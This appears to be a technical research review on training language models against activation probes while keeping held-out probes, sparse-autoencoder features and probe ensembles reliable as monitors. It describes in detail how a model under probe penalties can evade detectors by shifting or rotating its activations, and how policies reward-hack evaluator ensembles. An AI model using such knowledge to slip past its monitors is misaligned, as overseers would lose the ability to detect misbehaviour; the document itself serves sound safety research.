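The refit figure of 0.770 is oddly low. A held-out probe, also linear and at layer 20, scored 0.866 on the same model, so a linear probe must have been able to detect toxicity about that well there. The refit probes probably had too few toxic examples to learn from. If they again used 500 responses and 11% of those were toxic, they had about 55 toxic examples, half as many as the original probes.

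The small number of toxic responses is also a problem for testing. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If they also computed the AUROCs on 100 prompts, the 0.866 is based on 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of about 0.07. The held-out gap between that run and the single-probe run (0.866 against 0.938) would then be less than one standard error. The widest gap, between refit AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.992, would be about two and a half standard errors. This gap is worth following up, but it comes from one training seed, and Wehner and Fritz call for repeated runs and larger evaluation sets.

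Other evidence suggests that preference training disrupts probes fairly little. *grokking in multi probe dpo when the model learns something*, a forum post, describes DPO on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, with pairs chosen by a hallucination probe and a reasoning probe. The experimenters expected both scores to fall, but they stayed essentially flat over 200 steps. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, models lied less than 25% of the time after DPO and over 85% of the time after reinforcement learning with a weak detector. These DPO results are to be expected, because DPO puts pressure only on the text. For the same reason, Wehner and Fritz's DPO result gives little reassurance about penalising activations directly.

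Their fine-tuning runs did penalise activations. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUROC ended 0.032 below its value after plain fine-tuning, while the held-out probes ended 0.010 below and the refit probes 0.015 above. This is what one would expect if the model had partly evaded the penalised probe and little else had changed. But on 100 prompts, each of these AUROCs would have a standard error of around 0.025. The penalty also barely affected behaviour, since the difference between 38% and 35% toxic responses is less than half a standard error. It may have been too weak to test any of the probes seriously. The probes had learned from the model's own responses, but the penalty applied to activations on the training comments, which may have weakened it further.

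Toxicity also shows in the text, so a developer could detect it by reading the responses. Wehner and Fritz chose it as a convenient test case and expect probe-based training to be more useful against deception. It is unknown whether held-out probes would behave the same way with deception.

### How repeated use spoils a held-out probe

A developer who keeps a probe out of training but consults it after every run faces a problem that statisticians know from held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a holdout set gives a valid estimate only if the analyst chose the thing being tested independently of that set. Using the set to tune settings or decide when to stop breaks this condition.

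They demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels assigned by coin flip. No classifier can do better than 50% on such data. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in both. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest in a simple vote. On the holdout set, this classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate.

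A short calculation reproduces that number. A normally distributed quantity that must exceed one standard error averages about 1.5 standard errors, so each selected attribute has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Over a vote of 500 attributes, this adds up to 0.015 × √500 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations, which gives a holdout accuracy of Φ(0.34) = 0.63. Each attribute contributed almost nothing, and the analyst used the holdout set only to confirm her choices, never for training.

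The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a developer picks a checkpoint by its held-out AUROC. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and the developer measures each on 250 cases per class. The standard error is 0.014, and the largest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the selected checkpoint will look about 0.027 better than it is. If the checkpoints answer the same prompts, their errors are correlated, which multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.75 the bias is about 0.013, which is small, but many of the differences that researchers report are also small.

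*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the Zurich paper, reports refit AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, measured on 250 cases per class. Each is the best score over all layers, so the absolute values are slightly too high. The paper also uses the best layer for the original models, so the bias largely cancels when they are compared with the trained ones. The researchers were more careful with harmful behaviour, picking checkpoints by their scores on JailbreakBench prompts and then testing them on a different set, ClearHarm.

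New test data removes this kind of bias, because the bias comes from chance features of the sample. But if the models really differ in how well they evade the probe, the most evasive one will score just as low on new data, and correcting for that requires a different detector.

Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that using a detector to select models is much safer than training against it. He imagines that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Any misaligned model that fails is very close in its weights to one that passes, so if the developer penalises failure during training, misaligned models probably just become undetectable, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. If the developer instead trains without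 the test, discards models that fail and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, since prior odds of 1:9 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9:1 give even odds.

This seems right for his setup, but he grants that real developers use the scores of past attempts to choose the next one, so some overfitting is possible. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that the attempts are not independent, since the same people with the same understanding produce all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If nine others failed before it, the chance is only 21%, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who reports a pass should also report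 how many models failed.

The reply also disputes that a test is always more useful when kept out of training. The odds after a pass are the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If training on the test raised the base rate from 10% to 50% but made the test uninformative, the final chance would be 50% whether the model passed or failed. Few developers could estimate these quantities well enough to rely on this trade-off.

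Running the test again on the chosen model gives no new information, however the developer used it, because every surviving model has already passed. A second test of the same quality would raise MacDermott's 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's and it had played no part in the selection.

### Checking during training

Checking a held-out probe only at the end of training preserves it best, but can waste an expensive run. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, reports that the detectors that got worse in its experiments mostly did so gradually. A few checks during training would therefore have a better chance of catching the decline in time for the developer to stop the run. The post also warns that such checks easily turn into hill-climbing on the held-out evaluation, where the developer keeps adjusting the training until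 the score looks good.

The checks do more damage when the developer learns more from each one. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports that a dataset of n samples can support a number of questions exponential in n if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but only linear in n if each question depends on earlier answers.

Dwork and colleagues propose two ways to reveal less about the holdout set. In the first, Thresholdout, the analyst can query the holdout set only through an algorithm. If the training and holdout estimates agree to within a threshold, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout value with some noise added. This prevented the overfitting in the pure-noise experiment, but that experiment had 10,000 holdout examples and used looser settings than the proof requires. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence,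 the leading term of their bound is about 2,400 examples before constants, and few probe evaluations have that many.

The second method, SparseValidate, suits training runs better. The analyst asks only yes-or-no questions and can receive only a limited number of alarms. Suppose a developer makes up to 20 checks of whether the held-out AUROC has fallen below a preset limit, sees only yes or no each time, and allows at most one alarm. There are then only 21 possible sets of results. However the developer responds to them, a final check on the same data is at most 21 times as likely to mislead as one on fresh data. A chance of 1 in 1,000 on fresh data therefore becomes at most about 2%. A developer who saw 20 AUROCs to three decimal places would have no comparable guarantee.

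The limit has to be strict, because 20 independent checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A developer who wants an overall false-alarm chance of 5% has to set each check at about 0.25%, which means ignoring any drop smaller than about 2.8 standard errors. Early checks will therefore detect only large declines.

How the developer responds to an alarm matters more than the number of checks. Abandoning the run and starting again with a different method is close to MacDermott's discarding of failed models. Going back a few hundred steps, changing a setting and continuing until the alarm stays silent is closer to training on the probe, even if each check returns only one bit. A developer who expects to do this should use one probe for the alarms and keep a second unused until the end. The second probe needs to be as different as possible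 from the first. If their scores correlate at 0.8 across checkpoints, choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the first probe also selects on the second, 80% as strongly when measured in standard deviations. Two probes that share a layer, a data source and a labeller, like Wehner and Fritz's, may well be too similar for this.

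## Sparse-autoencoder features kept out of training

Two probes fitted to similar labelled examples may fail together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides detectors learned without labels. It is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few components, called features, out of many thousands. Some features track recognisable concepts, and a developer can set these aside as held-out detectors before training the model against a monitor.

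### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the form that *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives, the encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z:

z = σ(E(h − c) + b),

ĥ = Dz + c.

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one feature and measures how strongly that feature fires. The matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

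‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of z, and it pushes most of them to zero. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

Before σ, a feature's score is e·(h − c) plus a constant, where e is one row of E. So each feature is a linear probe with its negative scores clipped to zero. Unlike ordinary probe training, SAE training picks directions that help rebuild the activations from few features, whether or not those directions separate labelled examples.

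### What features add, and what they share with probes

SAE training uses no labels, so a labeller's mistakes can't affect the features' directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than a probe fitted to the original labels did. The feature's overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. A second detector that makes different mistakes from the first is still useful.

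On models that nobody has trained against a detector, though, SAE features usually detect less than plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. These probes beat the plain methods on only 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of a set of 60 tasks, but on only 8.7% once the plain probes could also combine tokens.

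One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. If training changed a model's wording, a developer could easily mistake this kind of failure for a hidden concept.

An SAE may also lack a feature for the target if the target was rare in its training data. In an image-model experiment, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) left pictures of one kind of fish out of the SAE's training data. A combination of features learned from other classes still detected 61% of the fish, with few false alarms.

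SAE features are computed from the same activations as the penalised probe, so shifts and rotations affect them too. A shift does more damage when the detector clips negative scores to zero, as an SAE does. In the earlier worked example, lowering every score by 4 left a linear probe's AUROC at 0.998. With clipping, the same shift turns nearly every score into a zero and the AUROC falls to 0.51. The scores before clipping keep their ranking, so a developer should record them as well.

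*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) demonstrated the effect in a toy network that compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and rebuilds them. The researchers penalised the output for one input until its AUROC was 0.505. Restoring that output's bias, a single constant, raised the AUROC to 0.815 on average over 100 networks. This worked only because they had frozen the encoder. When the encoder could train at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe on the compressed numbers did hardly better.

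### Running the check

Before training, the developer chooses features on one set of labelled cases, then uses a second set to measure each chosen feature's baseline AUROC and baseline firing rates on bad and good cases. The sets have to be separate because, with so many candidates, some will score well by chance. If 16,384 features carried no information and their errors were independent, the best would still reach an AUROC of about 0.60 on 250 bad and 250 good cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder came within 4% of fully trained ones at detecting a labelled concept with a single feature, so a high score for the chosen feature is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

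After training, the trained model reads the same labelled texts, and the old SAE encodes its activations. Since the wording is fixed, any change in a feature's score comes from the activations. The developer then checks whether the SAE's dictionary (its set of features) still fits, by measuring the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained:

Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation.

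An SAE trained before an ordinary change to a model often still fits the model afterwards. *SAE-FD* (2026) reports that after Vicuna-7B had learned eight tasks in sequence, its original SAE still explained 90.29% of the variance, down 4.36 percentage points. Removing half of a model's weights can worsen the fit more. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a crude pruning method raised the unexplained share of variance for Gemma 3 1B from 1.1% to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. A gentler method raised the unexplained share only to 2.4%.

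Adversarial training may be harsher on sparse-autoencoder features. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) blocked a language model's deception features, fine-tuned the model adversarially for a few epochs, and then kept blocking the same features. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to as much as 120. The experimenters concluded that fine-tuning had made the autoencoder's old dictionary of features invalid.

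Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the chosen features still work. If a concept moves to another direction that the SAE also covers, other features will reconstruct it and the error may not change. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (Mao, Zhu et al., 2026) applied an old SAE to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B after ordinary reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between real and reconstructed activations fell only from 0.987 to 0.971, although this roughly doubles the unexplained share, from 2.6% to 5.7%. Features associated with stock phrases became much less specific, and the share of their strong firings that fell on those phrases dropped by 0.244. The drop was 0.117 with an SAE fitted to the trained model, so the old SAE may have exaggerated the change.

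A concept can also be encoded in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the features most aligned with a truth probe flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but almost none on raw activations. Most of the probe's signal therefore lay outside those features. A developer can look for this kind of signal by fitting a probe to the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, before and after training.

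If the dictionary no longer fits, or the features have gone quiet, the next step is to translate the new activations back into the old coordinates. Both models read the same text, which gives a pair of vectors for each token: h from the original model and h′ from the trained one. The developer finds the matrix M and vector m that minimise

Σ‖Mh′ + m − h‖²,

and passes Mh′ + m to the old SAE. If training had only rotated the activations, so that h′ = Ah, the solution would be M = A⁻¹ and every feature would recover its exact old value.

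In general, a feature's translated score before clipping is the best linear prediction of its old score from the new activations, so translating a feature is equivalent to fitting a new linear probe with the feature's old scores as labels. The developer doesn't need labels for misbehaviour, and every token supplies a training example. But the fit requires many more tokens than the activation vector has entries, and it should be tested on text that wasn't used for fitting.

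Predicted scores also vary less than the scores they predict, so a translated feature can fire less often even when the prediction is good. Suppose a feature's old scores are normally distributed and it fires when they are more than two standard deviations above the mean, which happens on 2.3% of tokens. If the predicted scores correlate with the old ones at 0.8, they cross the same threshold on only 0.6% of tokens. Comparing AUROCs before clipping avoids this problem.

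### "Lost or Hidden?"

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested translation on image classifiers that forget old tasks as they learn new ones. They trained ResNet18 on two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each, and on two or ten tasks of 20 tiny-ImageNet classes each, comparing plain fine-tuning with three methods that reduce forgetting. After each task they fitted an SAE to the network's activations on that task's images, then applied it to the activations on the same images after later training. They counted a feature as active if it exceeded its original mean on at least 5% of the images.

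Plain fine-tuning on the second CIFAR-10 task lowered accuracy on the first from 93.3% to 66.9%. In most set-ups, fewer of the old features were active afterwards, but a linear translation recovered many of them and restored most of the accuracy of probes for the old classes. The translation worked best with Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep its old outputs. With that method, almost none of the tiny-ImageNet features were still missing after translation in the two-task test. With the other methods, recovery was incomplete, and in the ten-task test it tended to weaken as tasks accumulated. A non-linear translation recovered at most three more features than the linear one, and usually did slightly worse.

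Filus and colleagues also found no feature that was completely lost, but their criterion makes this almost inevitable. For each feature that later training had made inactive, they trained a classifier to predict from the new, untranslated activations whether the feature had originally fired. They called a feature lost only if translation did not restore it and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was exactly zero. Guessing by coin flip gives an F1 of about 0.09 for a feature that fires on 5% of images. The individual scores are more informative. F1 was 0.8 for a feature that responded to bison and green plants, but only 0.28 for one that responded to cats and cars, among other things.

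The experiment shows that old features can fail because the coordinates have moved, and that a simple map can correct much of this. It gives little evidence about language models trained against a monitor. Training did not reward the classifiers for lowering a feature's score, so it put no particular pressure on the features that the SAE read. Penalising a language model might move a concept in a way that no linear map can undo. The method that preserved old outputs also had the most recoverable features, but training against a monitor is meant to change the outputs.

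### Matching features in a new dictionary

A developer could instead fit a new SAE to the trained model and look for the old features in it. But two SAEs fitted to the same unchanged model can differ a great deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine between partners. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased the overlap.

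The absence of an old feature from the new dictionary is weak evidence that training removed the concept, because most features would fail to reappear even if the model had not changed. A developer can fit several SAEs to the original model and keep only the features that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this with 96 SAEs for GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others, though under a looser test that compared only decoder directions. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction, while the unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Using stable features would make the check more reliable, but a rare kind of misbehaviour may not have a stable feature.

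The unstable features also tended to span the same region of activation space in every SAE, though their individual directions differed. A concept that one SAE represents with a single feature may therefore be represented by a combination of features in a new SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) allows for this by fitting a weighted sum of the second SAE's features to each feature of the first.

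Matching can also fail if training rotates a feature's direction by more than 46 degrees, because the cosine between the old and new directions then falls below 0.7, even for an exact counterpart. Translating the activations before fitting the new SAE avoids this.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have held out SAE features while training a model against a probe or other features. Mao and colleagues came closest, in a second set of runs that penalised SAE features directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning had filled the model's reasoning with stock phrases in place of details from the image. For each chosen layer, they took the 20 features most associated with stock phrases and added a penalty whenever one fired more strongly than in the original model. Gradients passed through the frozen SAE. They combined this penalty with a feedback loop in which the model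 retried weak answers under prompts asking for visual detail.

On a safety dataset, GPT-4o judged from the text whether each piece of reasoning could be audited. The score multiplies its accuracy on auditable cases by its accuracy on the rest, so random guessing would give 0.25. The full method scored 0.561, compared with 0.484 when the penalty was applied to random features. This suggests that penalising the right features improved the text as well as silencing the features. But the difference is only about two standard errors on 530 test questions, and each figure comes from a single run.

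The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 0.394, is less useful because that run lasted 200 steps, while the full method stopped near step 100. Ordinary training had scored 0.685 around step 80.

After training with the penalty, the model's features also separated stock phrases from image details better than after ordinary training. Mao and colleagues measured this on up to 100 features per module, chosen by the same kind of ranking as the 20 they penalised, so the two groups probably overlap. Reporting results for the unpenalised features separately would have been close to a held-out test. Mao and colleagues fitted new SAEs to later activations only for the run without the penalty.

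## Combining several probes

A developer with several probes can use them in training or keep them for a check afterwards. A training penalty based on ten probes should be harder for the model to evade than one based on a single probe, and a later check that uses several probes should miss fewer bad answers than any one of them would. A probe used in training is no longer held out, so the developer has to decide how many to use in training and how to combine the scores, both for training and for the check.

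### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule averages the K scores. For linear probes, the average is itself a linear probe,

(z₁ + … + z_K)/K = w̄·h + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weights and constants. A frozen average of ten linear probes therefore has only one direction, and a single shift of the activations can defeat it like any other linear probe. Wehner and Fritz averaged probabilities instead of raw scores, which makes the penalty slightly curved, but its gradient is still a weighted sum of the ten weight vectors.

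Another rule flags an answer if any probe fires, which means comparing the highest of the K scores with the threshold. An answer counts as benign only if it lies on the benign side of every probe's boundary.

Two more rules apply only to training. For each batch of examples, the developer can pick one probe at random to supply the penalty or rotate through the probes on a fixed schedule. If each batch changes the model only slightly, both rules push it in about the same direction as averaging does. Random choice adds some noise because some probes are used more often than others.

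### What correlated errors cost

Suppose each probe's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ. The average of K scores then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Ten probes reduce the variance to 10% of its original value if their errors are independent, but only to 64% if ρ = 0.6. At that correlation, adding more probes cannot bring it below 60%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of members, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). By this formula, ten probes with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

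If probes make independent errors, flagging an answer when any probe fires catches most bad answers. Three probes that each miss 30% of bad answers jointly miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. But false alarms also accumulate. Ten independent probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, together flag 9.6% of good answers. Correlation weakens both effects. If the probes' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the three probes jointly miss 12% of bad answers, and the ten probes flag 5.8% of good ones.

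The rules can be compared fairly only at the same overall false-positive rate. The table below gives the share of bad answers missed when that rate is 1%, for three equally good probes that would each miss 30% alone. In the last column, the bad answers raise the score of only one of the three probes, and the probes' errors are independent.

| Rule | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 | Only one probe responds |
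|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 16% | 75% |
| Any probe fires | 8.8% | 21% | 44% |

Averaging works better when all the probes detect the same thing, because it cancels their separate errors. The "any probe fires" rule works better when each probe detects something the others miss, because averaging dilutes the one high score. This rule still misses more than the 30% that the right probe would miss alone, because the other two probes require a stricter threshold. A moderate correlation between the probes removes most of the advantage of either rule.

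### Different weights, similar scores

Wehner and Fritz argue that their probes were diverse because the weights of any two had a low cosine similarity, 0.25 on average and between roughly 0.17 and 0.33. They infer that such probes are less likely to "share the same failure modes". But cosine similarity compares the directions of the weights, while the inference needs the correlation between the scores. For two linear probes that correlation is

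w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It equals the cosine only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

Probes with dissimilar weights usually don't produce independent scores, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the activations it studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100 of them. Suppose two probes share one direction and each also has a private direction, in proportions that make the cosine of their weights 0.25. If the activations have 100 times as much variance along the shared direction as along each private one, the probes' scores correlate at 0.97.

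Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) show in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that the plain cosine can be misleading. They fitted probes on one dataset, tested them on others, and compared each with a probe fitted on the test task. The covariance-weighted formula accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting, while the plain cosine accounted for as little as 6%.

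Their Σ covers good and bad cases together, which suits their question but would overstate how much the probes' errors are shared. Any two working probes give high scores to bad answers and low scores to good ones, so their scores correlate. If each probe separates two equally large groups by four within-group standard deviations, the overall correlation is 0.8 even when the probes' errors are independent. To measure shared errors, a developer should compute the correlation separately within the bad answers and within the good ones.

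Wehner and Fritz don't report score correlations, so we don't know how independent their probes are. They rescaled each coordinate to equal variance before fitting, but coordinates that vary together can still give Σ a few dominant directions. A cosine of 0.25 is also well above chance. Gemma-3-1B's residual stream has about a thousand entries, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

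Some of the difference between the weights probably comes from the small samples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes 150 probes, each fitted five times with a different part of the data left out. The median cosine between the weights of a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. The difference between the average activations of the two classes barely changed, with a median cosine of 0.99. A probe's weights partly cancel noise, so they can vary while the probe relies on the same underlying difference. If training moves that difference, every version of the probe may fail.

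### Training against several probes

Suppose ten frozen probes have weight vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.25, and the model has to lower all ten scores by 4 to satisfy the penalty. The shortest shift that does this has length 7.0, which is less than twice the length of 4 needed to evade a single probe in this way. If the ten probes were perpendicular, the shift would need a length of 12.6.

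The shift also affects a held-out probe more when training penalises ten probes instead of one, because it runs along the direction the ten have in common, which the held-out probe shares. If the held-out probe has a cosine of 0.25 with each of the ten, its scores fall by 3.1 and its recall in the earlier worked example drops to 0.14, compared with 0.84 when training penalised only one probe. A new threshold would restore the recall, but a developer who kept the old one would detect less than if they had trained against fewer probes.

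The frozen detectors that failed in the Zurich paper, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, included a set of 16 non-linear probes under the "any probe fires" rule. The researchers had fitted this set so that benign text had to pass every probe, while each harmful token had to trigger only the one probe assigned to it, which encourages the probes to specialise. The training penalty was the sum of all 16 probes' penalties.

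Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned models on toxic comments to compare three ways of using ten frozen probes, which were averaging, random choice and timed rotation. They multiplied the probe penalty by a weight λ of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and measured the share of toxic responses after fine-tuning. Without a penalty, the share was 40%.

| Rule | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
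| Averaging | 36% | 42% | 39% | 38% | 38.75% |
| Random choice | 38% | 39% | 41% | 39% | 39.25% |
| Timed rotation | 37% | 36% | 32% | 34% | 34.75% |

Timed rotation had the lowest average, but with 100 prompts per run, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If the errors are independent, the 4-point gap between rotation and averaging is about 1.2 standard errors. At λ = 1, the weight used in the main experiments, averaging did slightly better than rotation. Those experiments repeated the rotation and no-penalty runs, and the results changed by about 2 points.

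More surprisingly, a thousandfold increase in the penalty made little difference. The model may have lowered the probe penalty by shifting its activations, so that a heavier penalty put no further pressure on its behaviour. The comparison covers only toxicity, not the probes' scores or the accuracy of held-out probes, so it can't confirm this explanation or show which rule best preserves a monitor.

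The Zurich researchers varied the number of probes in a different setting, refitting the probes throughout training. They trained Mistral 7B against sets of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 non-linear probes, and plotted harmfulness against general ability for the checkpoints of each run. The best trade-offs largely overlapped. Only the set of 64 did slightly better, and a single linear probe came close to all of them. For this model and target, adding probes at the same layer seems to have helped little when the probes were refitted during training.

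### The record of reward-model ensembles

Researchers have studied ensembles of reward models for longer than ensembles of probes, and reward models face the same problem because training optimises against their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, supplying the preference labels and measuring the true quality of the results.

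They tried the average reward, the lowest of the five rewards, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest reward corresponds to "any probe fires", since an answer scores well only if every reward model rates it highly. They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. All three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, choosing from more answers by average reward eventually made the chosen answers worse, but the other two, more cautious rules avoided this.

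In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well in most cases.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the answers chosen by the separately pretrained ensembles above the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with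 87.3% for the ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Probes fitted to one model all read the same network's representations. Fitting them on different samples or with different random seeds changes their weights but not their source of information.

Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of them, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had them. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The researchers suggest that training had pushed the outputs far from the reward models' training data, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

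*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several language models as evaluators. Combining their judgments made the reward smoother during training on school maths problems. But late in training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging should still help. The closer a proxy reward is to the true reward, the more of the improvement on the proxy carries over to the true reward. Averaging can bring the proxy closer, but it can't remove an error that every member of the ensemble makes.

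### Errors that every member shares

Later measurements suggest that shared errors are common even among detectors that look very different. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

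*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten judges, which provided as much information as 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These judges read text, so the figures don't transfer directly to probes. But probes that share a model, a layer and a labeller have even more in common, so their errors are probably not much less correlated.

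Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every member fails at once. Suppose three probes each miss half the bad answers, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. If all the misses are independent, the three probes jointly miss 12.5% of the bad answers, but the same pairwise correlations are consistent with a joint miss rate of zero or 25%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures the gap for 67 language models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so it is uncertain.

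A developer can measure joint misses directly by scoring the same labelled bad answers with every probe, but a small test can't rule out rare joint misses. If at least one probe catches each of 100 bad answers, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

The labels are essential because a shared error can't be detected from the probes' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any ensemble. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better. Disagreement between members measures only the errors they don't share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models disagreed more as training went on but still had weaknesses in common.

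A cleverer combination rule doesn't solve this either. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to select among 32 answers to each maths problem, and none of the rules they tried clearly selected better answers than the plain average. The ensemble did slightly better than its individual members. The experiment was a weak test of these differences because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

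Adding probes for different kinds of misbehaviour may improve detection more than adding probes for the same label. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single deception probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose the matched probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could achieve the same gain. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to run all the probes together, and each irrelevant probe would add false alarms.

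## Fitting a new probe after training

If training moves the direction that a group of old probes shares, they can all fail at once. A probe refitted after training can find the concept in its new place, if a probe of that kind can read it there. But the developer needs labelled examples to fit it, and a model that has stopped misbehaving produces few examples of misbehavior.

### The procedure

The developer collects cases labelled good or bad and divides them into a fitting set, a validation set and a test set. Cases that share a prompt, a template or an author should go in the same set, or the probe may do well on the test set by recognising what they share. The developer then runs the trained model on every case, records the activations at each layer and fits one probe per layer. The developer uses the validation set to choose the layer and the test set to measure the AUROC.

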